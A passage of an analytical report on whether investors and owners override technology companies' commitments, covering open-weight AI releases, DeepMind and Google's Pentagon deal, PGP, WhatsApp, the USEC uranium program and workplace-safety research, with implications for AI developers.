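The French company Mistral became known in 2023 for publishing the weights of its first models under a license that let anyone use them commercially. In February 2024 it introduced a flagship model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. The same day, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would sell the model through its cloud and invest €15 million.

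Mistral began moving toward closed models before its deal with Microsoft, although the timing of the deal suggests that Microsoft paid Mistral to withhold the weights. In December 2023, Mistral had started selling access to a model called Mistral Medium, also without publishing the weights. Microsoft's investment was small, at less than 1% of Mistral's recent valuation of about $2 billion. Mistral needed something to sell, and its best model was the obvious choice.

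Mistral did not stay closed either. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, though only for research and other non-commercial use unless the user bought a license. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under terms that allow commercial use. It has kept some other models closed. If Microsoft had obtained a lasting right in 2024 to keep Mistral's models closed, these later flagships would probably have been closed too.

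Stability AI, the company that worried OpenAI's leaders in 2022, kept its models available but tightened their licenses. It became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download and use commercially, subject to rules against harmful uses. The company spent heavily and earned little. In December 2023 it began charging businesses a membership fee to use its newer models commercially, and in March 2024 its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive.

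Users protested when Stability applied restrictive terms to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. The next month the company changed the terms so that anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue could use the model commercially for free, while larger businesses needed a paid license. Both groups could still download the weights and examine how the model worked. The new terms limited public use of the model, but much less than keeping it closed would have.

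Stability would have faced the same cloud bills if its founder had owned the whole company. Its investors wanted it to survive and presumably welcomed the new revenue, but that doesn't mean obligations to them overrode the company's openness when it changed the license.

### Chinese developers and the stock market

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, offer a more direct way to look for shareholder influence because they went public while publishing their models. Both were losing money when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange within a day of each other in January 2026. In February both released new flagship models, Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5, and published the weights.

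Neither company became secretive immediately after listing its shares, though a few weeks is too short to show how public investors will affect them in the long run. Investors who bought the shares knew that both companies gave models away, and both had other things to sell. Zhipu installs and maintains models on customers' own computers, so a customer who could download GLM-5 might still pay Zhipu to make it work. MiniMax runs consumer apps, including one for chatting with fictional characters.

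Alibaba, a public company since 2014, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, including the first of its Qwen3.5 series in February 2026. But in September 2025 it kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed and sold access to it. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it can make money when a customer runs a free Qwen model on its servers, but it earns more from its largest model by being the only seller.

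All of this could have happened without any shareholder demanding it. Alibaba's managers, for example, would still have the same reason to keep Qwen3-Max closed. DeepSeek, which is not listed on a stock market and has published its leading models, also puts pressure on all three companies to keep publishing, since developers who can get a good model for free have little reason to choose a closed one.

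### Contract terms and the need for revenue

The cases look quite different once the contracts are considered separately from the companies' need to earn money.

| Case | Stated preference for openness | Investor's right over publication | What changed | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Founding promise | None known | Weights withheld | Revenue and safety |
| GPT-3 license, September 2020 | Founding promise | Microsoft's exclusive license | Publication became harder | Contract, after OpenAI had already chosen secrecy |
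| GPT-4, 2023 | Founding promise, already weakened | Microsoft's broader license | Weights and design withheld | Competition and safety; Microsoft's role unknown |
| OpenAI's open weights before October 2025 | Founding promise and 2022 plan | Probably a limit or need for consent | No blocked release identified | Unproven |
| Mistral Large, 2024 | Earlier open models | None known | Weights withheld, later flagships published | Revenue |
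| Stability AI, 2023–24 | Earlier open models | None known | Commercial use restricted | Revenue |
| Qwen3-Max, 2025 | Earlier open models | None known | Largest model kept closed | Revenue |
| Zhipu and MiniMax, early 2026 | Earlier open models | None known | No turn to secrecy | Not applicable |

Only OpenAI had a known investor with rights directly related to publication. No case clearly meets all four conditions for an override, though OpenAI's is the least certain because the contract wording is missing. A company that closed its models to earn money can publish again when its business changes, as Mistral did, but one that has sold exclusive rights has to buy them back or persuade the holder to give them up.

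Whether an investor wants secrecy also depends on what else it sells. Microsoft paid to keep GPT-3 to itself, and it gained from exclusivity while it was the main reseller of OpenAI's models. It has since signed an open letter supporting open weights, along with Meta, Mistral and more than 20 other companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* attributes this to Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, which can earn money from hosting many developers' models.

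## What happens to a developer's conditions after it is bought?

Microsoft had to bargain for each right it held over OpenAI's models. A company that buys a developer outright gets nearly all such rights at once, since it chooses the directors, pays the staff and owns the technology. Founders can set conditions before they sell, but afterward they have no votes and usually work for the buyer, so there may be nobody outside the company who can enforce those conditions.

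The AI lab DeepMind, the encryption company PGP and the messaging service WhatsApp all had firm policies when larger companies bought them. Each buyer kept to those policies at first but later abandoned at least one.

### DeepMind's terms

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up that Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered it money and computing power. Hassabis said in interviews after the sale that Google had accepted two conditions, that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and that it would set up an ethics board.

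In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to Hodson for *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine profile that 9to5Google summarized. The agreement kept Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. If DeepMind ever created artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ethics board would have sole control of it.

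The companies did not publish the agreement or say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was complying. It isn't clear whether the military ban was in this agreement, in another contract or only a spoken assurance. It is also unclear who could have sued, because the other party to the contract was DeepMind, which Google now owned. The clause about AGI had no practical effect on Google in 2014, because nobody was close to building such a system.

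### The talks that ended in 2021

DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a stronger arrangement. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. Google answered that a separate structure made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind, according to press coverage quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, an online forum post.

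In April 2021, Google called off talks about making DeepMind a separate legal entity. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. A separate entity would have had its own directors, who could have refused Google's requests, but the executives on the ethics board report to Google.

Google had a fair point about the money, since DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019 alone and few owners would keep covering such losses at a lab they could not direct. The founders should have insisted on a separate structure before the sale, when they could still have turned Google down.

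In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. This gave him far more influence over Google's AI, but it also made the 2014 terms harder to apply. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and nobody can say which parts of Gemini count as DeepMind's technology and which as Google's.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the end of the long-standing firewall between the lab and its parent. Google disputes this and says the lab keeps its research autonomy.

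### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google also had its own weapons policy, which it adopted under pressure from its staff. In 2018 about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and let the Maven contract expire the next year. The principles were public, but Google could change them.

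Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis himself announced the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the lab considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. Google DeepMind said its researchers could still publish and contribute to the wider field. There is no public evidence that the 2014 terms protected publication. Competition probably explains this change better than ownership, since OpenAI had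 become secretive about its models two years earlier without being bought.

### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." More than 600 employees had just signed a letter asking CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse. Over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

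The Pentagon contract bars the use of Google's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports, but it also says that Google cannot "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making." Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* concluded that the limits therefore have no legal force. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reported that Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract and that Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, defended it to employees.

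Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab, had spent two months trying to prevent it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. He wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says nothing came of it. He also asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean in support. Turner doesn't quote private conversations, and he admits that readers can't check his descriptions of them.

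Turner guessed that Google could shrug off losing 100 research engineers but might listen if ten people it could hardly replace were ready to leave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly argues that scarce staff have power because they can walk out. But this works only if they want to use that power, and Turner could not find enough who did.

Staff who objected had few other options. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) noted that the BBC had found several others who had recently quit.

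Other Google DeepMind staff want a union. In a May vote of the lab's Communication Workers Union members, 98% backed the effort, Fortune (2026) reported. On November 12, that union and Unite asked a British government committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

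In December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that organizers hope for an agreement that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds. It would give employees a written right and an outside body to defend it, which DeepMind's founders never seem to have had. But winning a ballot might not be enough, because when British law forces an employer to recognize a union, it normally requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could decline to discuss anything else.

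### Did Google override DeepMind?

DeepMind stated its preference before the sale, and Google controlled the lab as its owner. Technology from the lab then went to a military customer that the founders had meant to exclude. Google itself signed the contract, so the link to the owner is direct. On these facts, the case meets all four conditions for an override.

Hassabis's name is on the blog post that explained the end of the weapons pledge, so he may have changed his mind since 2014 rather than been overruled. But an executive who disagreed with the owner might also have signed it, and no public evidence shows which is true.

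An independent DeepMind might also have accepted military work. OpenAI, which no one had bought, removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and by May 2026 it had a Pentagon deal similar to Google's, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products. A smaller lab without Google's money would have found that threat even more frightening. Still, Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer that controlled its own contracts could refuse, whereas by 2026 the people at DeepMind who wanted to refuse could only ask Google to do so.

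### PGP's source code

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files that he designed with human rights workers in mind. US authorities investigated him for three years over whether he had broken the laws against exporting strong encryption. He then founded PGP Inc. and sold it in December 1997 to Network Associates, a security software firm.

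People who rely on encryption need to know that it has no back door, a hidden way for someone else to read their messages. Zimmermann published PGP's source code, the human-readable instructions from which the program is built, so that experts could look for one. Users who didn't trust the company's version could also build their own copy from the code. PGP was never open source in the full sense, because users could not distribute modified copies.

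Network Associates kept this up for nearly three years. In October 1999, responding to rumors of a back door, Zimmermann, in *A Statement from Philip R. Zimmermann*, wrote that the new owner had carried on the tradition and still employed his engineers. He added that weakening PGP would not be in its business interests. (A later news story says Network Associates stopped publishing the code when it bought the company, but Zimmermann was there and had no reason to cover for it after he left.)

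New managers took over the PGP division in late 2000 and decided to publish less of its source code. Zimmermann resigned in February 2001. In his farewell note, *Zimmermann leaves Network Associates* (Zimmermann, 2001), he said that published code had proved every version through 6.5.8 free of back doors, but that he could offer "only my own assurances" for 7.0.3, the latest version.

Sandra England, who ran the division, replied that nothing had changed. She said the company would still publish all the code related to encryption and would hold back only parts such as the user interface and the firewall. Publishing those would mean "turning over the crown jewels of our product line," according to IT World Canada's *PGP creator resigns from NAI*. That August the division posted the code for its cryptographic toolkit, which *PGP Source Code Now Available For Download* (Price, 2001) described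 as the foundation of all its desktop and server products.

The retreat was partial, and England had a reasonable commercial argument for it, but it defeated much of the purpose. Users type a secret passphrase into the interface, where a few hidden lines of code could send it to someone else even while the encryption code worked perfectly. Users also could no longer build the whole program themselves.

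When eWEEK asked Zimmermann why he had left Network Associates (*PGP Creator Zimmermann Moves On*, 2001), he said the company "didn't necessarily agree" with his position on publishing code. He also felt that ten years on one project was long enough. No public document shows that he made publication a condition of the sale. His 1999 statement suggests he relied on the new owner seeing publication as in its own interest. If so, that protection ended when managers arrived who saw it differently. This is a clearer override than DeepMind's, because the founder openly opposed the change and the owner made it anyway.

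The policy of publishing PGP's source code returned when the product was sold again. Network Associates put PGP up for sale and at first found no buyer. Zimmermann asked the company to sell it back to him or, failing that, make it open source, telling Tober in *Zimmermann to Network Associates* that it was "locked in intellectual property prison." In August 2002 a start-up called PGP Corporation bought it, and soon published the full code of version 8.0 for review. Its chief technology officer, Jon Callas, told InternetNews for *PGP Lifts Its Hood* that this was another way of proving the product's quality. The company's website still offered source code in 2005, and its chief executive boasted there that no other security software company did the same.

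The two owners had different businesses. Network Associates sold many products to large companies, and PGP was a small part of its business. PGP Corporation had little else to sell, its customers cared about trust, and it competed with GNU Privacy Guard, a free replacement with open code. McCullagh (2001) reported in *Phil Zimmermann leaves NSI, says PGP source should be published* that Network Associates' secrecy had driven programmers toward that replacement.

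GNU Privacy Guard could read PGP's messages because both followed OpenPGP, a public standard that any company may use. Network Associates owned PGP's name and code, but it could not withdraw the standard. Zimmermann's other measures to protect his users depended more on who owned his company.

### WhatsApp, advertising and encryption

Jan Koum and Brian Acton built WhatsApp on the principle that it would not carry ads. They charged users $1 a year and expected this to pay for a private and secure service once enough people used it. In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the company for $19 billion. Koum assured users that day that WhatsApp would still have no ads.

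Acton later told students at Stanford that he "didn't have the full clout to say no" to the offer because he owned only a minority stake and had investors to consider, according to Fortune (2019). The investors influenced the sale, which gave control of WhatsApp's policy to a company that made nearly all its money from advertising, but they don't seem to have objected to the policy itself.

WhatsApp's subscription could never have earned enough to satisfy Facebook. Acton pointed out that a billion users paying $1 a year would bring in $1 billion annually, and Facebook wanted several times that. He suggested charging users a small fee after a certain number of messages, but Facebook's management rejected the idea.

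The founders' contract let them collect all their remaining stock at once if Facebook introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent, according to The Next Web. Acton told Forbes that when he decided to leave in 2017, Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring such plans and had not implemented them. He chose not to fight, and gave up about $850 million in stock that he would have received by staying another year. Koum left in 2018.

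The clause would have been weak even if Acton had won. It did not forbid advertising, and it gave users no rights. The founders were going to receive the stock anyway if they stayed, so the main consequences for Facebook of breaking the promise would have been paying them early and perhaps losing them. Once the last shares had been paid out, the clause no longer had any effect. WhatsApp introduced advertisements in the summer of 2025, long after both founders had left.

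In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the 2014 review of its merger with WhatsApp. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. Two years after the review, WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook. The fine did not undo the merger or enforce the founders' promises to users.

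Acton blamed himself more than the buyer. He said that Facebook "isn't the bad guy" and that he had sold his users' privacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *WhatsApp Co-Founder Talks Selling 'Users' Privacy' to Facebook*. He later put $50 million into the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit that develops a rival encrypted messenger.

One part of that privacy survived Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The app uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode a message, and the company cannot read it. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in 2014, and the founders finished adding this protection, their strongest, under Facebook's ownership in April 2016. Facebook kept the encryption despite questioning it while preparing to show targeted ads, according to the Forbes interview *WhatsApp Cofounder Brian Acton Gives The Inside Story On #DeleteFacebook*.

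No known contract term required Facebook to keep WhatsApp's encryption. It most likely did so because encryption proved compatible with advertising. WhatsApp shows ads in a tab separate from private chats, and can choose them using facts such as a user's city and language without reading any messages. Removing the encryption would also have been hard to hide and might have driven users to Signal or other rivals. Facebook later adopted the founders' policy as its own. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, made private messaging part of the company's strategy, and the company later extended end-to-end encryption to its Messenger app.

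### What made a promise last

| Promise or policy | Form | Who could enforce it after the sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: no military use | Condition of sale, text not public | Unclear | Pentagon gained classified access to Gemini in 2026 |
| DeepMind: ethics board controls AGI | Signed agreement, text not public | The board, whose members were secret | Never tested in public |
| Google: no weapons work | Published principles | Nobody outside Google | Removed in 2025 |
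| PGP: full source code | Established practice | Nobody | Cut in 2000, restored by the next owner in 2002 |
| WhatsApp: no advertising | Public promise and a stock clause | The founders, until they left or their stock was paid out | Ads in 2025 |
| WhatsApp: end-to-end encryption | Added after the sale | Nobody known | Still in place |

No outside party had the power to stop the owner from breaking these promises. WhatsApp's founders came closest, but they could only have claimed stock. Ben & Jerry's got more protection when it sold itself to Unilever, because the contract gave a separate board authority over its social mission.

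How much the owners had to give up to keep the promises explains the results better than how firmly the founders worded them. DeepMind had a signed agreement and WhatsApp's encryption had none, yet the encryption has survived better than DeepMind's terms. Google gave up little in 2014 by keeping its promise not to put DeepMind's technology to military use, because the lab was then known mainly for software that played video games. By 2026 the Pentagon was offering AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is small next to Google's revenue, but refusing also risked the treatment Anthropic got.

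A condition can still be useful if it only delays the owner. WhatsApp went 11 years without ads after Facebook agreed to buy it, and Network Associates published PGP's full code for almost three years. Founders may reasonably sell on those terms if they need the buyer's money and think the early years matter most. But the early years may matter least for an AI developer, because its founders are usually most worried about systems nobody has built yet. The buyer may have had a decade to change its mind by the time those systems exist.

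## What does evidence from other industries show about investors and safety?

DeepMind's founders had nobody outside Google to enforce their terms after the sale. The United States government was in a stronger position when it sold its uranium enrichment company to private investors in July 1998, because it kept the right to give part of the company's work to someone else.

The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) enriched uranium for nuclear power plants. It was also the government's only agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, under a program meant to keep bomb material away from terrorists and hostile states. The more Russian uranium USEC bought, the less it could profitably produce.

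### Why USEC had reason to buy less

In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel over 20 years and sell it to the United States for an expected $12 billion. Under the eventual terms, USEC paid for the enrichment, which made up about two thirds of the fuel's value, and resold it to electric utilities. The first contract set a price of $82.10 per separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, according to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), a history by a State Department adviser.

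Falkenrath (1996) pointed out in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* that USEC could make a unit itself for about $60. Demand was flat, so each Russian unit replaced one of USEC's own and reduced its profit by about $22, or about $120 million a year at the planned rate of 5.5 million units. USEC was also paying a Russian ministry that competed with it for customers.

USEC's managers probably had more freedom than Falkenrath thought. He believed they would violate their fiduciary duty if they did anything but maximize profit, but the business judgment rule would have let a board argue that controlling the supply of Russian fuel was worth the cost, as USEC itself later argued. Still, no duty to shareholders required the directors to value disarmament for its own sake.

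Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed the sale from inside the government and helped delay it. In June 1998, after leaving the council, he warned in the Wall Street Journal that managers' responsibility to shareholders would probably conflict with national security. He told the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2000 that the council had concluded that neither regulation nor a threat to end USEC's exclusive role would restrain the company.

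Stiglitz's most striking evidence dates from before USEC had any private shareholders. He testified that when Russia offered to sell much more uranium, USEC declined and paid what he called "hush money" to keep the agreement secret. Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* describes a similar refusal in July 1996. Russia offered fuel from 18 tons of weapons uranium, but USEC would take no more than 12 because larger deliveries would make its own plants less profitable. Neff, a physicist, had proposed the program in 1991 and was a persistent critic of USEC.

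The company was already resisting the purchases while the state owned it. Its managers may have been thinking of future shareholders, since they were preparing it for sale, but the government had also told them to run it like a business. Private ownership made this conflict harder to manage but did not create it.

### How the sale itself did damage

The government tried to protect the program before it privatized USEC. In 1996 it had the company sign a five-year contract with Russia that fixed prices and quantities. A 1997 agreement let the government replace USEC or appoint additional buyers, and required USEC to keep buying through the following calendar year if it resigned.

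The government then undermined its own precautions by giving USEC a large stock of natural uranium, which made the company more valuable to investors. Russia was also trying to sell natural uranium, because a 1996 law had left it to find buyers for the part of the fuel's value that came from natural uranium. In June 1998 Russia reached a preliminary deal with three Western companies, but it collapsed within weeks, after the companies learned how much uranium USEC planned to sell.

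Arms Control Today's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, also by Neff, reports that officials promoting the sale overruled warnings about this. Russia interrupted its shipments, and Congress spent $325 million to buy the unsold uranium and restart the program. The Treasury had received about $1.9 billion from selling USEC. The government, as the seller, put the price of the shares ahead of the program before private shareholders could demand anything.

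### The demand for $200 million

In the fall of 1999, USEC threatened to resign as the government's agent unless it received $200 million over two years. The market price of enrichment had dropped, while the price USEC paid Russia rose with inflation. Richard Miller, an analyst for the union at USEC's plants, gave the House these figures in 2000.

| | Dollars per unit |
|---|---|
| USEC's average selling price, including old contracts | about 110 |
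| Average cost of production at USEC's plants | about 97 |
| Price paid to Russia, with shipping | 88 |
| Selling price in new contracts | 80–83 |
| Cost of making one more unit, outside the summer | about 60 |

At the average selling price, USEC made $22 on each Russian unit. It could have made $50 by producing one more unit itself, because it had to pay for its plants whether or not they were busy. Neff said USEC was wrong to claim it could produce more cheaply than it bought. He was right about the average cost, but a company decides how much to buy based on the cost of producing one more unit, and USEC was right about that.

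GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, found that USEC was earning less on the Russian fuel than it had projected when it went private, but was not losing money. USEC wanted the government to make up the shortfall. It would, however, eventually have to replace its old contracts with new ones that paid less than it owed Russia. USEC told the auditors that it recognized its national security responsibilities, but that its priority was to remain profitable and maintain maximum value for shareholders.

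The Energy Department replied that USEC's true need might be "much lower, or zero." Arms Control Today's *After Stumble, 'HEU Deal' Back on Track* noted that the company was spending $100 million that year on dividends and another $100 million on share buybacks, together equal to the amount it wanted from taxpayers.

The government then began interviewing companies that might replace USEC. On December 1, USEC's board voted to keep the role without the money. The company said that giving it up would cost more in the long run, because a replacement could have sold the Russian fuel in competition with USEC.

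Stiglitz had therefore been right about the conflict but too pessimistic about the remedy. The threat to replace USEC worked even though, as GAO found, the committee overseeing the program had never drawn up the required procedure for choosing a replacement. Timbie thinks the episode supports both sides of the earlier argument, because USEC's demand confirmed the critics' fears and its retreat showed it had a commercial interest in keeping the job.

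### How the program ended

USEC wanted a lower price once the fixed contract ran out, and proposed paying Russia less than the market price averaged over three years. It was also asking the government to impose duties on its European competitors. Neff calculated that USEC could resell the fuel for nearly twice what it paid if it won the highest duties it sought, and he feared that Russia would walk away from such a deal. Sewell, a senior vice president at USEC, replied for the company in *A Response to Thomas Neff’s ‘Decision Time for the HEU Deal’*. He said that Neff had ignored storage and transport costs, and that the company's interests were aligned with the government's.

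Both governments approved the formula in June 2002. According to Timbie, the United States had withheld its approval until USEC promised to build a modern enrichment plant. The contract provided for adjustments if Russia seemed likely to receive less than $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013. *United States, Russia Approve New "HEU Deal" Contract* (Scoblic, 2002) cites an American analyst who said the Russians felt Washington had forced unfair terms on them.

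The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. By then, Russia had diluted all 500 tons, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, according to USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013). *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013) reports that Russia earned $17 billion, more than it originally expected.

Deliveries fell behind schedule in the late 1990s, mostly because Russia stopped shipping when it couldn't sell its natural uranium. USEC's shareholders never overrode the program, although the company tried to make the government pay for continuing it.

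USEC did escape a different promise, made to the Treasury, to keep both its plants open until 2005. The promise had several exceptions, including one that applied if USEC's credit rating fell below investment grade. On February 3, 2000, despite poor earnings prospects, USEC announced that it would buy back 20 million shares. Standard & Poor's downgraded its debt the next day, and USEC closed its Ohio plant in 2001. Miller accused the company of engineering the downgrade. He pointed to a report on how buybacks could free USEC to close a plant, written by an analyst at Morgan Stanley, the bank that had led USEC's share offering. Weak demand was also hurting USEC's credit, so the motive remains disputed. The promise protected jobs and the domestic fuel supply, not safety, but it was easier to escape because USEC could trigger the exception by paying its shareholders.

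The company closed its last old plant, in Kentucky, in May 2013, while the technology for the promised replacement was still being developed with government help (World Nuclear News' *DoE uranium transfers in question* (2014)). By then its shares had repeatedly fallen below $1, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *USEC Fact Sheet* (2013).

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

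Researchers have looked for patterns across many companies, starting with workplace injury records, because one company isn't enough to determine how often investors make businesses more dangerous.

Stock analysts publish earnings forecasts for listed companies, and missing one by even a cent can make the share price fall sharply. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or barely beat their forecasts with those that missed or comfortably beat them. The first group is more likely to include managers who strained to reach the target. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

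OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that narrowly met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, a difference of roughly 12%. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other factors, the difference was 5% to 15%.

Injuries were more common where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each employee was producing more. Both findings are consistent with managers cutting spending and rushing work to meet a target.

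The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody assigned companies at random to barely meet a forecast. A busy year might raise both output and injuries without any pressure from investors. But companies that comfortably beat their forecasts were presumably busy too, and they had fewer injuries, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Analysts can also make companies safer. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage. These companies invested more in safety, were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it, and discussed it more often on calls with investors. Analysts may prefer to cover well-run companies, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers used methods designed to reduce this problem, but such methods rarely remove it.

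The two findings are compatible. Managers who are close to missing a forecast have a reason to cut corners, while having more analysts makes it more likely that someone will ask about accidents. Both effects were stronger where unions were weak. Workers there have less protection from rushed managers, and outside scrutiny makes more difference.

### Private equity, pollution and activist funds

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021) that injury rates fell after private-equity funds bought publicly traded American companies, by roughly 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces. These funds buy whole companies, usually with a good deal of borrowed money, and aim to sell them within several years, so one might expect them to neglect safety more than ordinary shareholders do. The finding fits Caskey and Ozel's result, because a company that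 leaves the stock market no longer has quarterly forecasts to meet. However, funds choose their targets and might pick companies that were about to improve anyway.

The results for nursing homes were much worse. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta studied American patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Homes owned by private equity attracted healthier patients, which would hide any harm in a simple comparison of death rates. The researchers therefore used how far patients lived from different facilities, since people tend to choose a nearby one for reasons unrelated to their health. They estimated that going to a private-equity home raised short-stay patients' risk of death by about 11%. Nurse staffing also declined. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and may not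 hold for others.

In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Shive and Forster compared greenhouse gas emissions at American companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies were less likely to pollute than public ones, but private companies backed by private equity or venture capital were no cleaner than public companies. Among public companies, those with more mutual-fund ownership emitted less. The comparison controls for industry and location, but companies that stay independent may differ in ways the study did not measure, such as having a founder who lives near the plant.

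Akey and Appel studied hedge-fund activism, in which a fund buys a minority stake in a company and presses its managers for changes. In *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, they found that toxic emissions fell by about 17% at the plants of targeted companies, mostly through lower production rather than cleaner processes. People living nearby still benefited, but some of the pollution may have moved to companies that took over the lost production.

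### Who pays for the accident

Private equity is associated with fewer injuries in one study and more deaths in another, so the type of owner cannot be what decides the outcome. Caskey and Ozel's data suggest that how much injuries cost a company is a better explanation. Among companies facing the same kind of pressure, the link between earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries did more to raise a company's workers' compensation premiums. It was also weaker at companies that did a lot of business with the government, which can refuse contracts to firms with poor safety records (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017)).

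An owner who pays for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, and an investor who wants higher profits may also push to prevent them. Nursing-home owners pay less of the cost of poor care. Patients and their families often can't judge the quality of nursing before they choose a home, and an owner who cuts staff saves money immediately. This comparison is only suggestive, since injuries and nursing-home deaths differ in many other ways.

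The cost of poor safety influences managers only if they notice it. Caskey and Ozel point out that a company may pay for injuries only later, through higher wages or trouble hiring, while its managers have to meet an earnings target this quarter. Unions and analysts can help by raising the subject before those costs appear. Hedge funds, by contrast, reduced emissions because they thought the plants were producing too much.

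### How far this carries over to AI

AI developers resemble nursing homes more than factories with expensive accident insurance. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Customers may be unable to tell whether the developer tested the model thoroughly. On this evidence, investors who want faster growth are more likely to make an AI developer less careful, unless lawsuits, insurers or customers make it pay for the harm.

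The size of the effect in other industries does not apply to AI developers. Workplace injuries are common enough for insurers to price and researchers to count, while the worst accidents AI developers worry about may never have happened. A developer could shorten its tests for years without any visible result, which makes the pressure from investors harder to detect and perhaps harder to resist.

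OpenAI also made most of the testing decisions while it was privately owned, when it had no analysts' forecasts to meet. The closest equivalent is the $100 million revenue goal that Mira Murati said OpenAI had to reach in 2022 to keep receiving money from Microsoft. Like a forecast, it was a fixed number with a penalty for missing it.

Doing business with the government could push a company toward safety or away from it. In Caskey and Ozel's sample, companies that just met an earnings forecast had more injuries, but the increase was smaller among those that did a lot of government business, probably because agencies could turn away dangerous contractors. In 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions. In USEC's case, the government wanted the safer outcome and could turn to other companies. It would have much less leverage over an AI developer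 whose models it could not easily replace.

Once AI developers sell shares to the public, researchers could repeat Caskey and Ozel's comparison by checking whether testing times are shorter in quarters when a company barely meets its forecast. The developers would need to publish their testing times.

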